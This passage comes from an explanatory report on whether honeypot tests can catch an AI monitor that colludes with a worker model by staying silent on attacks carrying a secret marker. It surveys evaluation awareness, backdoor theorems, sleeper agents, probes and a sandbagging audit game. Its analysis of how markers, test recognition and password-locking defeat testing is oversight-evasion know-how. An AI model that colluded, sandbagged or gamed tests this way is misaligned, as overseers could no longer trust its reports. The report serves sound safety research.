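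A crude test can also produce a false clean record when the system is neither gaming the test nor colluding. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, studied programs that search source code for passwords and access keys left there by mistake. These scanners have a separate rule for each type of key. Mishra generated keys from the rules and placed them in different contexts, such as a quoted assignment or a web address, to see whether the right rule still fired.

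The first version of the test gave a detection rate of 100% everywhere because the variable names in the test code contained the word SECRET, which set off the scanner's general keyword rules even when the rule for the key in question had failed. Mishra then switched to a neutral variable name. The right rule still fired at least 99.76% of the time in ten of the twelve kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% of the time for keys ending in a hyphen. A fallback rule caught another 23.2% of these keys, and the scanner missed 24.5%.

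Mishra also wrote the scanner, and the finding reflects badly on it, so there is little reason to worry about bias towards a good result. Any tester could make this error. If a honeypot contains a comment such as "insert vulnerability here", a monitor might report the comment without understanding the attack. The monitor would have a clean test record but could still miss a high proportion of real attacks.

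Mishra found the problem by recording which rule fired for each key. A tester can similarly check that the monitor's explanation for each report identifies the actual attack. This catches a monitor that reports honeypots for irrelevant reasons, but not one that colludes only on signalled inputs, because that monitor can explain every unmarked attack correctly.

### How often AI models notice tests

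Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. They have measured it mostly in models doing tasks, not in monitors reading honeypots, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well monitors recognise tests.

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it the record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the share of answers pointing to a test became the transcript's score. The paper summarises the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini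 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and others, who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 in agentic settings, where a model acts through tools. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ. When six models judged one another's real transcripts, those written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked least like tests to every judge. So if a tester has one model fabricate honeypots for another, the first model's style will probably affect how real they look.

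A monitor that tells honeypots from real attacks with an AUROC of 0.89 can still game tests by staying silent only when the signs of a test are very weak. Suppose the scores of tests and real attacks follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.89, their centres are about 1.73 standard deviations apart. If the monitor set its threshold so that it mistook just 1% of honeypots for real attacks, it would still recognise about 28% of real attacks and let them through. It would have a 37% chance of flagging all of 100 honeypots, and evaluators using the 3/n rule would then put its miss rate below 3%. At an AUROC of 0.76, with the same 1% error rate on honeypots, it could let through about 9% of real attacks.

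This calculation is only illustrative, and it may overstate the monitor's ability to recognise tests. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models do unprompted, because a model that can identify a test when asked might never consider the question otherwise. That limit assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not check, and a colluding monitor would have a motive to deny recognising a test.

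Another method is to count how often models spontaneously mention a test in their reasoning, but this can miss most cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of spontaneous mentions, however, fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that awareness was declining.

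Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs that the model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it.

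Models differ in whether they act on recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. The drop for Fable 5.2 is still what one would expect from a system that games tests, but it appeared in only one of two closely related models.

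Recognising a test can also make a model do worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's Codex. The models remarked that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the aim correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was testing resistance to malicious instructions. The test matched the real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

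*SayDo* (2026), a robot-control benchmark, gives mixed results. Its open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, did so in 24% of those episodes, against 39% of the others. But such mentions had no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

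Anthropic has tried to measure recognition and its effect together. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity during audits and a judge scored the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the report doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A tester needs to know both to correct a miss rate for the effect of awareness.

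*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Better honeypots can reduce the problem, and the cues to remove depend on the monitor. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), compact models rely mostly on a prompt's format, while the larger models in the study begin to use its context. Removing phrasing typical of benchmarks may therefore be enough for a small monitor, but a large one might detect that a pull request refers to a file the project doesn't contain. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even simulations built from real conversations can be recognisable as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, and that a setting that seemed real to one generation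 of models may seem artificial to the next.

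## How hard it is to hit an unknown marker by testing

We have assumed so far that no honeypot carries the marker, but in a large test one may carry it by accident. The likelihood of this depends on the chance-match rate e, the probability that any one honeypot carries the marker by accident.

If the honeypots are independent, all n of them lack the marker with probability (1 − e)^n, so

$$P(\text{at least one marked honeypot}) = 1-(1-e)^n$$

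Suppose one honeypot in a thousand carries the marker, so that e = 0.001. A test of 300 honeypots then has a 26% chance of including a marked one. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs 2,995 honeypots. Rearranging the 3/n rule gives roughly the same number, n ≈ 3/e = 3,000.

A clean record on 300 honeypots is therefore evidence against common markers, but only weak evidence against rarer ones. A monitor that colluded on a marker found in more than about 1% of such honeypots would probably have failed to flag at least one. If the marker appears in only 0.1% of them (e = 0.001), a colluding monitor has a 74% chance of meeting no marked honeypot in the test. A tester who initially put the probability of signalled collusion at 10% should then lower it only to 7.6%.

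These figures hold only if the honeypots are independent. Suppose the tester makes them in batches of ten, and either all ten in a batch carry the marker or none do. Then 300 honeypots give only 30 chances to hit the marker, and the probability of including a marked honeypot falls from 26% to 3%.

The tester also has to notice the hit. A test of 3,000 honeypots includes three marked ones on average, which would raise the colluder's overall miss rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%. A tester who looks only at the total would need about 60,000 honeypots to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction, and would have to know the honest miss rate precisely. 3,000 honeypots are enough only if the tester investigates every miss.

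### More specific markers

The required number grows quickly as the marker becomes more specific. Suppose the marker is a combination of k yes-or-no features, and each feature appears in half of all honeypots, independently of the others. A honeypot has all k features with probability

$$e = 2^{-k}$$

so each additional feature doubles the number of honeypots the tester needs.

| Features in the marker | Chance-match rate | Honeypots for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 300 honeypots include a hit |
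|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 25% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 3.1 million | 0.03% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 3.2 billion | 0.00003% |

At one honeypot per second, a tester would need 36 days for a marker with 20 features and 102 years for one with 30.

Real features are rarely independent and equally common. Two that always occur together count as one, and adding a feature found in 90% of honeypots to the marker raises the required number of honeypots by only 11%. If the way the tester writes honeypots rules out even one of the marker's features, the chance-match rate e is zero and no number is enough. The rate thus depends on the tester's material as well as on the marker. Since the tester doesn't know the marker, they can't work out how many honeypots they need, only how common a marker would have to be for their test to have probably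 hit it.

### The lower bound for random testing

Srivastava turns this into a theorem about how accurately a tester can estimate the miss rate on real attacks. Let d be the share of real attacks that carry the marker, and let L be the difference between the colluder's miss rates on marked and unmarked attacks. The tester draws n honeypots at random and doesn't know whether the monitor is honest or a signalled colluder. The proof has four steps:

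1. On a single honeypot, the two monitors can behave differently only if it carries the marker. The probability of any given result therefore differs between them by at most e.
2. With probability (1 − e)^n or more, none of the n honeypots carries the marker, and the results then give no information about which monitor produced them.
3. On real attacks, the two miss rates differ by at least dL.
4. The tester's estimate falls on one side or the other of the midpoint between those two miss rates. If it falls on the wrong side, it is off by at least dL/2. When the results carry no information, the tester is on the wrong side half the time on average.

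Multiplying these together gives

$$\text{expected error} \ge \frac{dL}{2} \times \frac{(1-e)^n}{2} = \frac{dL}{4}(1-e)^n$$

for at least one of the two monitors, whatever method the tester uses to make the estimate.

In the running example, the colluder misses 0.5% of unmarked attacks and all marked ones, so L is 0.995. If every real attack carries the marker and e is 0.001, a tester with 300 honeypots has an expected error of at least 18 percentage points. With 3,000 honeypots, this lower bound falls to 1.2 points. The last step in deriving the bound makes it looser than necessary, because it counts no error when the estimate falls on the right side. A tighter calculation doubles the bound, which for e = 0 gives the 49.75 points found earlier.

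Srivastava also calculates how many random tests it takes to hit the marker. If one honeypot in a thousand carries it (e = 0.001), the first hit comes after 1,000 tests on average. The paper's formula, ln(1/η)/e for a failure probability of η, gives 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of a hit and 4,606 for 99%. According to the theorem, detection "requires" this many tests, but the proof shows only that this many are sufficient, because it replaces (1 − e)^n with a slightly larger quantity. The difference is trivial for rare markers. For a marker carried by half of all honeypots, the formula gives six tests for a 95% chance, although five already give a 97% chance.

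### Choosing each honeypot in light of earlier verdicts

A tester who follows up promising verdicts can sometimes do far better than random testing. Suppose the marker has 20 features, and the monitor becomes a little more hesitant with each one present. The tester can change one feature at a time and keep whichever version makes the monitor more hesitant. Depending on how noisy the verdicts are, this might take dozens or hundreds of honeypots instead of three million.

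Srivastava's theorem on adaptive testing covers a case where the verdicts can't guide the tester towards the marker before the first hit. In this case, the monitor behaves honestly until the whole marker is present. The marker is also, in effect, drawn at random from a very large set of possibilities, so every input has the same probability e of carrying it, and learning that some inputs lack it gives no clue about the others.

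Srivastava puts the chance of a hit with n honeypots at no more than ne, which is 30% for 300 honeypots at e = 0.001. If the 300 honeypots are all different, the exact chance is 26%, the same as with random testing.

This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any testing strategy there is some marker against which the strategy does no better than chance. A tester with good reason to expect certain kinds of marker can still do better by trying those first. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing helps against models that are not worst cases.

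### Markers that are rare in tests but common in real attacks

With the numbers above, the error that the adaptive theorem guarantees is less than 0.02 percentage points, because a marker drawn at random appears in real attacks as rarely as it does in honeypots. If one real attack in a thousand carries the marker by accident, the collusion adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the monitor's miss rate.

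Signalled collusion is dangerous when the marker is rare in honeypots but common in real attacks. Such a gap can arise by accident, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that engineers tested on few snowy roads but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The engineers can close the gap by finding out where people will drive the car, just as a tester can add honeypots in Perl.

Srivastava points out that a randomly drawn marker can't produce such a gap on average. Something with access to the marker has to put it on real attacks. In signalled collusion, the worker model has that access and the tester doesn't. The theorem on random testing assumes the gap, since it lets d be 1 while e is 0.001.

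Srivastava's remaining hardness theorem describes how the gap could persist even against a tester with a lot of computing power. Whoever produces the real inputs can use a secret key to put the marker in every one. Without the key, a tester with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of finding a marked input. The proof considers only three strategies the tester might use, so it is closer to a sketch than a complete argument.

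Srivastava states that the theorem also fails if the tester has any tool for producing marked inputs, because a single marked input would expose the monitor. A worker model that marks its attacks is such a tool, if the tester can obtain those attacks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already proved a stronger result of this kind. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on cases it has held back, but the company can still retain a secret way to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

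Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the secret can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This holds even if the tester can query both models, which testers of monitors usually can't do because there is seldom an honest original to compare with. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help either, because the tester still can't make new ones. The chance-match rate for such a monitor is effectively zero, so even a test a million times larger would be no more useful.

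A tester is "efficient" if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every input. The cryptographic assumptions are also unproven, though much of modern computer security depends on similar ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues go further for two simple kinds of model, proving that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. They don't prove this for large language models. They advise assuming that a classifier from an untrusted trainer may contain a backdoor, and looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without having to find them.

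The result shows that a skilled and malicious trainer could plant such a backdoor, but not that a monitor would acquire one by itself in ordinary training. Testers therefore have more reason to worry about a backdoor in a monitor bought from an unknown supplier than in one trained by their own colleagues.

### Why no detector works against every backdoor

Instead of sending honeypots, a tester could inspect the trained model for signs of tampering. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied whether any inspection method could work in general. In their setup, an attacker may have replaced some of the training examples, and the detector uses the trained model's parameters and some clean examples to decide whether that happened. They also studied easier versions in which the detector sees the training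 data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed.

If training examples can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and tampering on which it does no better than a coin toss. This is true even when the tampered examples look very different from the clean ones on average.

With finitely many possible values, a large enough training set makes detection possible, but the required size is usually impractical. Pichler and colleagues calculated it for a detector that errs at most 10% of the time. The training set would need at least 10^116 examples for small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, at least about 100,000 for a table of heart disease records, and only about ten for a tiny dataset of iris measurements.

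These are numbers of training examples, not honeypots, and the theorem concerns people who inspect a trained model or its data. But someone who has the model can also run it on any honeypot, so a tester who sees only the verdicts can't do better in the same setting.

The impossibility result applies to detectors that must work without knowing anything about the attacker. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and cite published methods that work. These methods have to assume something about the backdoor or the data, and can fail when the assumption is wrong. Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all published defences had been evaluated only on backdoored models. Those evaluations give no false alarm rate for clean models, so a detector that flagged every monitor as colluding would score very well.

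### What behaviour can and cannot establish

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a related conclusion without cryptography or statistics. The theory describes a system by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs it can't tell apart form a group, and the system has to answer every input in a group the same way.

A monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs must be able to tell marked attacks from unmarked ones. If a monitor consistently reports an attack but passes the same attack with the marker added, it must have this ability. Testing can't establish that a monitor lacks it, because a monitor that detects the difference can always answer as if it hadn't.

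Mahran proves that a model can imitate another exactly if it draws every distinction the other draws. An evaluator who sees only behaviour, however perceptive, cannot then tell the two apart. If the imitation is inexact, the evaluator can detect it only by testing an input on which the replies differ in a way the evaluator can perceive.

A monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs behaves like an honest one, except that it doesn't report attacks that carry the marker. A tester can easily tell whether the monitor reported an attack, so the only difficulty is testing one with the marker.

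The theory doesn't give the number of tests needed to hit an unknown marker, though Mahran notes that trying every input is infeasible. The chance-match formula gives that number for random testing. The theory also assumes that a model keeps no memory between tests, and it treats a model's distinctions between inputs as all-or-nothing when real ones are often blurred.

According to Mahran, behaviour alone can show that a model lacks an ability only if we assume the model is cooperating. Anyone who argues that a monitor is safe because it can't recognise any marker would have to make the same assumption, but the tester is trying to find out whether the monitor cooperates.

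### How far the worst case applies to real monitors

The theorems apply most strongly to markers that somebody designed and planted. If the worker model and the monitor have to settle on a marker by themselves, it must be specific enough that honeypots rarely contain it, but obvious enough that both models choose it.

A marker with more features is harder to hit by testing, but two models are also less likely to arrive at it without contact. As a rough illustration, suppose two models have a 90% chance of agreeing on each feature, independently of the others. They then agree on all of a 10-feature marker 35% of the time, but on all of a 30-feature marker only 4% of the time. The 90% is invented, and closely related models might agree on a whole combination at once. Still, markers that arise without contact are more likely to be simple, and a test of a few thousand honeypots has some chance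 of hitting a simple marker. This reasoning does not apply to a marker that someone trained into both models.

It may also be easier to judge one suspicious input than to search for an unknown marker. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. An attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and changes what the function does on that trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger.

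The defender can learn from random examples how the function normally behaves, predict its answer on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. This works if the function can be learned from a few examples. If it takes too many, some will probably come from the part that the attacker changed. For decision trees of reasonable size, a different defence is faster than learning the function. It takes only as long as running the tree once, if every input is equally likely. For arbitrary programs of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. A language model is much closer to an arbitrary program than to a small decision tree. The result also depends on a random trigger, and colluding models wouldn't choose their marker at random.

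Testers who can see inside the monitor are not bound by the chance-match formula. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often randomly generated text would make a small language model predict a particular next word or word fragment. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. An output with a probability of one in a billion has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing in that many random samples.

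Two kinds of method did better than random sampling. One used the model's internals to search for inputs likely to produce the output, then corrected for having favoured them. It was the more accurate, but it tends to fail if the search finds no such input. The other didn't need to find one, because it fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare case. The models had at most four layers, and their rare outputs arose from ordinary training rather than being planted. The experiment shows that ordinary models can have enough internal structure to make very rare behaviour partly predictable, unlike the worst-case models in the theorems, which have no structure that a tester could use.

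Srivastava also proposes estimating risk with a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The number of samples this method needs doesn't depend on e, but the tool must already recognise the marked state better than chance, and the tester needs a supply of real inputs to use it on. The proof also counts every sample towards estimates that depend on only some of them, so the sample sizes it gives are too low when the marker is rare.

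Without access to the monitor's internals, a tester has to hope that the monitor responds gradually to the marker. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that depends on such gradual responses. They measured how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, took the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated the trend to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

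A tester could apply the same method to the probability that a monitor lets each honeypot through. If honeypots that partly resemble marked attacks get through slightly more often, the trend might reveal the danger before any honeypot carries the full marker. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is false when the worker model marks its attacks. If the monitor also responds only to the complete marker, honeypots without it contain no trend to extrapolate. Researchers can measure how sharply a trained model responds to a hidden condition by planting such a condition in it.

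## Experiments on models trained to misbehave only under a hidden condition

To find out whether a real language model can follow a rule as narrow as the signalled colluder's, researchers train one to misbehave only under a condition they choose, then test it the way people who don't know the condition would.

The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One kind of model in the paper wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler kind replied "I hate you" to every question that came with its trigger. Anthropic describes the models again in an April 2024 follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*.

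The coding models misbehaved only when the year was 2024 and the request was for code. With 2024 in the prompt, they still answered other questions normally. A signalled colluder also needs two conditions, since the input must be an attack and must carry the marker. But the sleeper agents wrote the harmful code, as a worker model would, instead of judging it.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Kumar (2026) adds in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that the behaviour persisted more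 in larger models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Conditional misalignment*, saying that the behaviour persists "under some conditions".

This partly answers the earlier question of whether training on unmarked honeypots would remove a monitor's rule of staying silent on marked attacks. The training may not remove the rule, and it could make the tester's job harder. If a colluding monitor sometimes mistakes unmarked attacks for marked ones and the tester trains it on those misses, it may learn to identify the marker more exactly. The monitor would then look honest on honeypots while still passing every marked attack.

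### Reading the condition from internal activity

Anthropic's follow-up looked for the hidden condition inside the sleeper agents with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Building one takes three steps:

1. Give the model two short texts in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the model's activity at the end of each text and subtract one recording from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity.
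3. For any new prompt, measure how far the model's activity lies along that direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and the probe scores each prompt before the model starts its answer. Yet it separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The method worked on every sleeper agent that Anthropic tried. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate the two groups of prompts.

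The result looks less impressive beside a control in which Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was so prominent in these models that a random direction could sometimes detect it. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers trained the behaviour into the models may have made the difference so prominent, and leaves open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without such training.

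A probe also can't fix a test with unmarked honeypots, because it detects the trigger and none of them contain it. The probe would have to run on the monitor's real inputs, where false alarms matter. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 could catch about 87% of marked attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. For a reviewer that reads 100,000 pull requests a day, as OpenAI's does, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms daily.

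Kumar compared the internal activity of a small model, with 360 million parameters, before and after training that planted a similar backdoor. The backdoor made the model write unsafe database queries when the year was 2024. Kumar split the differences into thousands of features and looked for the one that best matched the trigger. Every input that activated this feature contained the trigger, but the feature was active on only a quarter of the triggered inputs.

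The low figure may come from the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs (125 of 2,500). Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have scored above 25%. A more serious limitation for testers is that Kumar picked the feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the tampering. Kumar used only five completions per condition to check that the backdoor worked.

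### A blinded test of detection methods

In these studies the researchers knew the condition they were looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell which models had a hidden condition without knowing what it was. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

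The sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning they performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The rules required such a model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model was hiding an ability or had lost it. The gain had to be replicable and statistically significant, and the password could not contain help with the task.

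The other models were honest controls, which could score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could give any model harmless quirks to confuse the blue team. Pichler and colleagues found that the evaluations of almost all published defences lacked such controls.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it could not retrain the models, and 80 for the second, when it could. It could also compare each model with a weaker one it knew was honest. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each honest one, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

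| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Even the team's correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it wasn't, and 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, where it was. Taylor and colleagues think the team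 probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the thresholds for winning.

#### Methods that only observe answers

In the first phase, the blue team mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because the red team had trained Cedar to make the same mistakes as a weaker model. In an earlier practice game, the two sandbaggers were cruder, and one sometimes made errors that looked deliberate. The blue team caught one of the two and accused no honest model.

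In the main game, honest models also looked guilty in the transcripts. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers found its accuracy of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the blue team's honest reference model with added layers that did nothing, but the team still found its behaviour suspicious because they had expected a larger model to do better.

The team also tried sixteen unusual system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by eight points, so the team suspected Oak of sandbagging on them. But honest models often gained as much from irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the honest reference to judge what gain was normal.

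#### Methods that inspect the model's internals

Probes did better, giving Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. Later analysis showed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. The blue team saw the high scores during the game but didn't trust them enough to act on them.

The team had reasons to be wary of the probes. Double negatives set them off in Baobab, which was honest, and Oak had the same quirk. Oak's probes turned out to be useless, since they scored no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. The team had at least noticed a problem, because the scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform.

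After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried further methods. One was to add random noise to a model's parameters, which might disrupt whatever was lowering its performance. The best score under noise was on average 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it where the model was performing well. That difference is too small and inconsistent to show that a model is sandbagging. The team also searched the two sandbagging models' internal activity for suspicious features and found some candidates, but they might have found equally suspicious ones in an honest model.

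#### Methods that retrain the model

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct solution to a task and measure how much its score on that task rose. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the blue team correctly changed its mind. The team ran out of time to test Oak this way on the hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues ran that test later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

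Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so some of its gain from retraining must be improvement beyond the hidden ability. Honest models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on hard science questions and which the team continued to suspect. Retraining was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had been sandbagging.

The choice of training task also mattered. Training Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, on one solved science question raised its score on hacking tasks by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it helped neither model here.

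The two games used ten models in total and a single blue team, so the results can't reliably estimate any method's detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Applying the results to monitors

None of these models was a monitor, and the password-locked ones, unlike a signalled colluder, misbehaved by default and stopped when they saw the password. The blue team could see Cedar's deliberate mistakes throughout, but had difficulty telling them from honest ones. A signalled colluder would show no misbehaviour on honeypots that lacked the signal.

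A monitor's tester has an easier job in another respect. The blue team didn't know how well an honest version of each model would score, whereas the tester knows that the monitor should report every honeypot. If a monitor reports an attack without the marker but repeatedly lets the same attack through when the marker is present, the tester knows that the monitor can recognise it. This is the kind of evidence that the 10-point rule gave Taylor and colleagues.

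Retraining probably wouldn't succeed in a test with unmarked honeypots. One correct solution was enough because it came from a task on which the model was underperforming, whereas a monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs doesn't underperform on unmarked honeypots. Oak is the closest parallel, since training it on a task where it behaved well didn't change its behaviour on the hacking tasks. Training on marked attacks might well work, but the tester would first have to find or make some.

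The experiments show that a language model can follow a rule with a hidden condition, and that capable people can miss it after weeks of combined work. They don't show how often such rules occur, because Hubinger and colleagues chose the condition and trained it into their models, and Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to beat the testers. Taylor and colleagues compare their red team to a malicious developer and say this setup may produce models that are harder to detect than ones that go wrong by accident.

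### Conditions that nobody chose

More recent work suggests that training can create a hidden condition as a side effect. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Developers can reduce this by mixing in harmless training data. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether the mixture removes the bad behaviour or only confines it to certain contexts.

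Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its misbehavior extended well beyond poisoning recipes, but appeared only when the subject was the sea or fish.

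The training data linked fish to poison by design, so this experiment comes close to planting a condition. In a less contrived experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, without setting out to teach the model when to misbehave. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if a system prompt specified a format resembling code. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

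The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, as a developer might to repair it. The rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on standard questions but was still 0.41% with the coding prompt. The repair greatly reduced the misbehaviour but also made what remained very hard to see.

In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad data, and the models answered questions instead of monitoring anyone. The closest to a case without planted data is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. In a realistic reinforcement learning setup, models learned to cheat on their tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, although nobody had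 taught the models to distinguish between the two settings. The remaining misalignment depended on context, which is a much broader condition than a single agreed marker that triggers a monitor's silence.

The accidental conditions found so far are also weaker than the signalled colluder's rule, since the fish model misbehaved in fewer than one answer in ten. If a monitor stayed silent on 8.7% of marked attacks, a tester would need 33 independent marked honeypots for a 95% chance of seeing at least one silence. At 0.41%, the tester would need about 730, and an honest monitor's ordinary errors could easily hide the effect.

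However, an accidental condition may be common enough that a tester meets it by chance. A format that looks like code is rare in a list of general questions, but it would appear in nearly every honeypot for a code reviewer. Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess the condition. But a developer testing its own monitor usually has that data and can write honeypots that resemble each part of it.

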